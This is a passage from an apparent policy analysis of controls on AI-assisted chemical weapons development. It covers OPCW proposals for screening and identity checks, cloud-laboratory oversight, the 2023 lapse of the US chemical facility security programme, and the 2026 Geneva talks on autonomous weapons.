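- screening requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals
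- testing models for dangerous abilities before release

The group adapted these ideas largely from proposals for biological software. They are suggestions, and the OPCW can't impose them.

Screening suits some tools better than others. Software that predicts toxicity is useless to a drug company or a regulator if it blocks queries about toxic molecules. An identity check works better for such software because it limits who can use it without reducing what it can do.

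An identity check also takes time only once, whereas a filter's mistakes take time every year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 50,000 users and an identity check takes each of them half an hour. That is 25,000 hours in total. If those users make 50 million requests a year and a filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it will block 50,000 requests by mistake. At half an hour per appeal, that is 25,000 hours every year. A company could reduce this by applying the filter only to users whose identity it had not checked, although a verified user can still have bad intentions.

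Testing these tools before release takes no time from users, but small university groups develop many of them and could struggle to pay for the tests. Few people are qualified to run the tests, and the results might be sensitive. A government laboratory that already works on defence against chemical weapons could do the testing for these groups.

None of this works well for open-source software that people install on their own computers. The OPCW group wants the organisation to keep an up-to-date list of vendors, paying special attention to tools that the public can use without any verification. The list would show the OPCW where to concentrate its outreach, but it would also identify the least protected tools, so the OPCW should keep that part confidential.

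Cloud laboratories are easier to regulate because the provider runs the machines and sees every order. The group recommends examining who can log in, how the provider confirms their identity, what records it keeps and which orders it accepts. These checks matter more when the provider also supplies the materials, because authorities that watch for suspicious chemical purchases would then see only the laboratory's own purchases.

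Only 15 known organisations ran cloud laboratories in 2025, so a common standard seems achievable. Honest customers would lose little, since they already give their names and describe their experiments. Of all the proposed duties on companies, this one probably offers the most protection for the least interference with research, although few attackers may need a cloud laboratory.

Scientists can also restrain each other. The OPCW supports ethical guidelines for chemists, and its advisers want closer ties with AI developers, professional societies and journals. Journals could ask for a security review before they publish a dangerous method. Codes of ethics might lead a well-meaning researcher to leave out a detail, as Urbina and his colleagues did, but they won't deter a terrorist.

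### Controls on materials

Controls on chemicals work the same way whether an attacker got his instructions from a chatbot, a book or a friend. The CWC limits trade in the chemicals on its schedules, and the Australia Group's members coordinate export controls on a wider range. The European Union has restricted public sales of some chemicals used in home-made explosives since 2014. It tightened the rules in 2021, and sellers must now report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Controls like these can prevent bombings as well as chemical attacks.

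The United States has weakened one of its main controls. In 2007 it set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to keep terrorists from attacking chemical sites or stealing from them. GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit published in September 2026, reports that the programme classed some 3,200 of about 45,000 American sites with hazardous chemicals as high-risk. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The government also checked staff and some visitors against its list of suspected terrorists.

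Congress let the programme expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios (2023) reported. The United States therefore dropped a control on materials four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when advice about chemistry was becoming easier to get.

The programme had not returned by September 2026. Site owners now decide how much security they need, and the agency that ran the programme can no longer make them fix problems. It offers voluntary help instead, but has stopped most on-site assessments because of staff cuts. Active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025.

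Companies and officials told GAO that the most serious loss was the check for terrorist links, which companies can't do themselves because the government keeps its terrorist watchlist secret. By the time the programme ended, it was continuously checking about 500,000 people and had found 13 who were on the list.

The checks cost the agency roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 for each person found. That figure excludes what companies spent, and being on the list doesn't prove that someone was planning an attack. But it also doesn't count people who never applied for a job because they expected a check. The price looks low compared with the harm from one serious theft.

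GAO recommended that the agency find ways for companies to voluntarily have their staff checked. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation, and GAO accepts that a voluntary scheme without a regulatory framework would raise complex legal and practical questions. The agency said it was still exploring what it could do under its existing powers.

Nobody has measured how much the lapse has increased the danger. The agency has not assessed the effects, and auditors can no longer use its old inspection data in their current form. GAO relied heavily on officials and on representatives of six companies and three trade associations. The representatives are well informed but can't speak for the whole industry, and the officials may have an interest in defending their old programme.

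Even so, there is a good case for bringing the programme back. It acted on a stage where AI gives an attacker little help. It chose sites mainly by the amount and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held, so it would barely have affected a chemist working with small amounts. But it would have done nothing about a state that makes its own chemicals.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

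The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but on 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 agreement that restricts booby-traps and blinding lasers, made progress towards one.

After five days of UN talks in Geneva, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on "killer robots" over the next two years, according to conference chair Julien Thöni, quoted in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports more cautiously that they will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The states left open whether it would be legally binding.

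About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Before countries met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to keep machines from killing without human control or accountability. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings.

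One diplomat who supported new laws told reporters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems fair. After more than ten years of talks about these weapons, governments now have a drafting task and a date. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block the text in 2028, and the states that opposed binding rules this year have given no sign that they will accept them then.

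Members of the same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. ABC News reports that autonomous weapons have not spread widely either, although activists say that some forces have already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently. The laser ban is not a very encouraging precedent, because armies gave up little by accepting it. A drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link is much more valuable to them than a blinding laser.

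Even a strong treaty would not cover most of the harm linked to AI in war so far. A rule against weapons that choose their own targets would not apply to Maven or, by the Israeli officers' account, Lavender, because people approve the targets. It would also not apply to most of the drones that kill civilians in Ukraine, because they have human pilots.

A treaty would do more to prevent the use of large numbers of cheap autonomous drones to massacre people, which has not yet happened. It would apply at the delivery stage, and if it regulated how armies use weapons, it would have little effect on civilian research. Rules on the underlying software would hinder civilian research much more, because the image recognition that can guide a weapon also has many peaceful uses.

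The News International reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did that when consensus talks stalled, and they had treaties within a few years. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and several European countries near Russia have since left the landmine treaty. A treaty negotiated this way on autonomous weapons would probably begin without the countries that make the most advanced autonomous weapons. It might still make those countries more reluctant to be seen using them.
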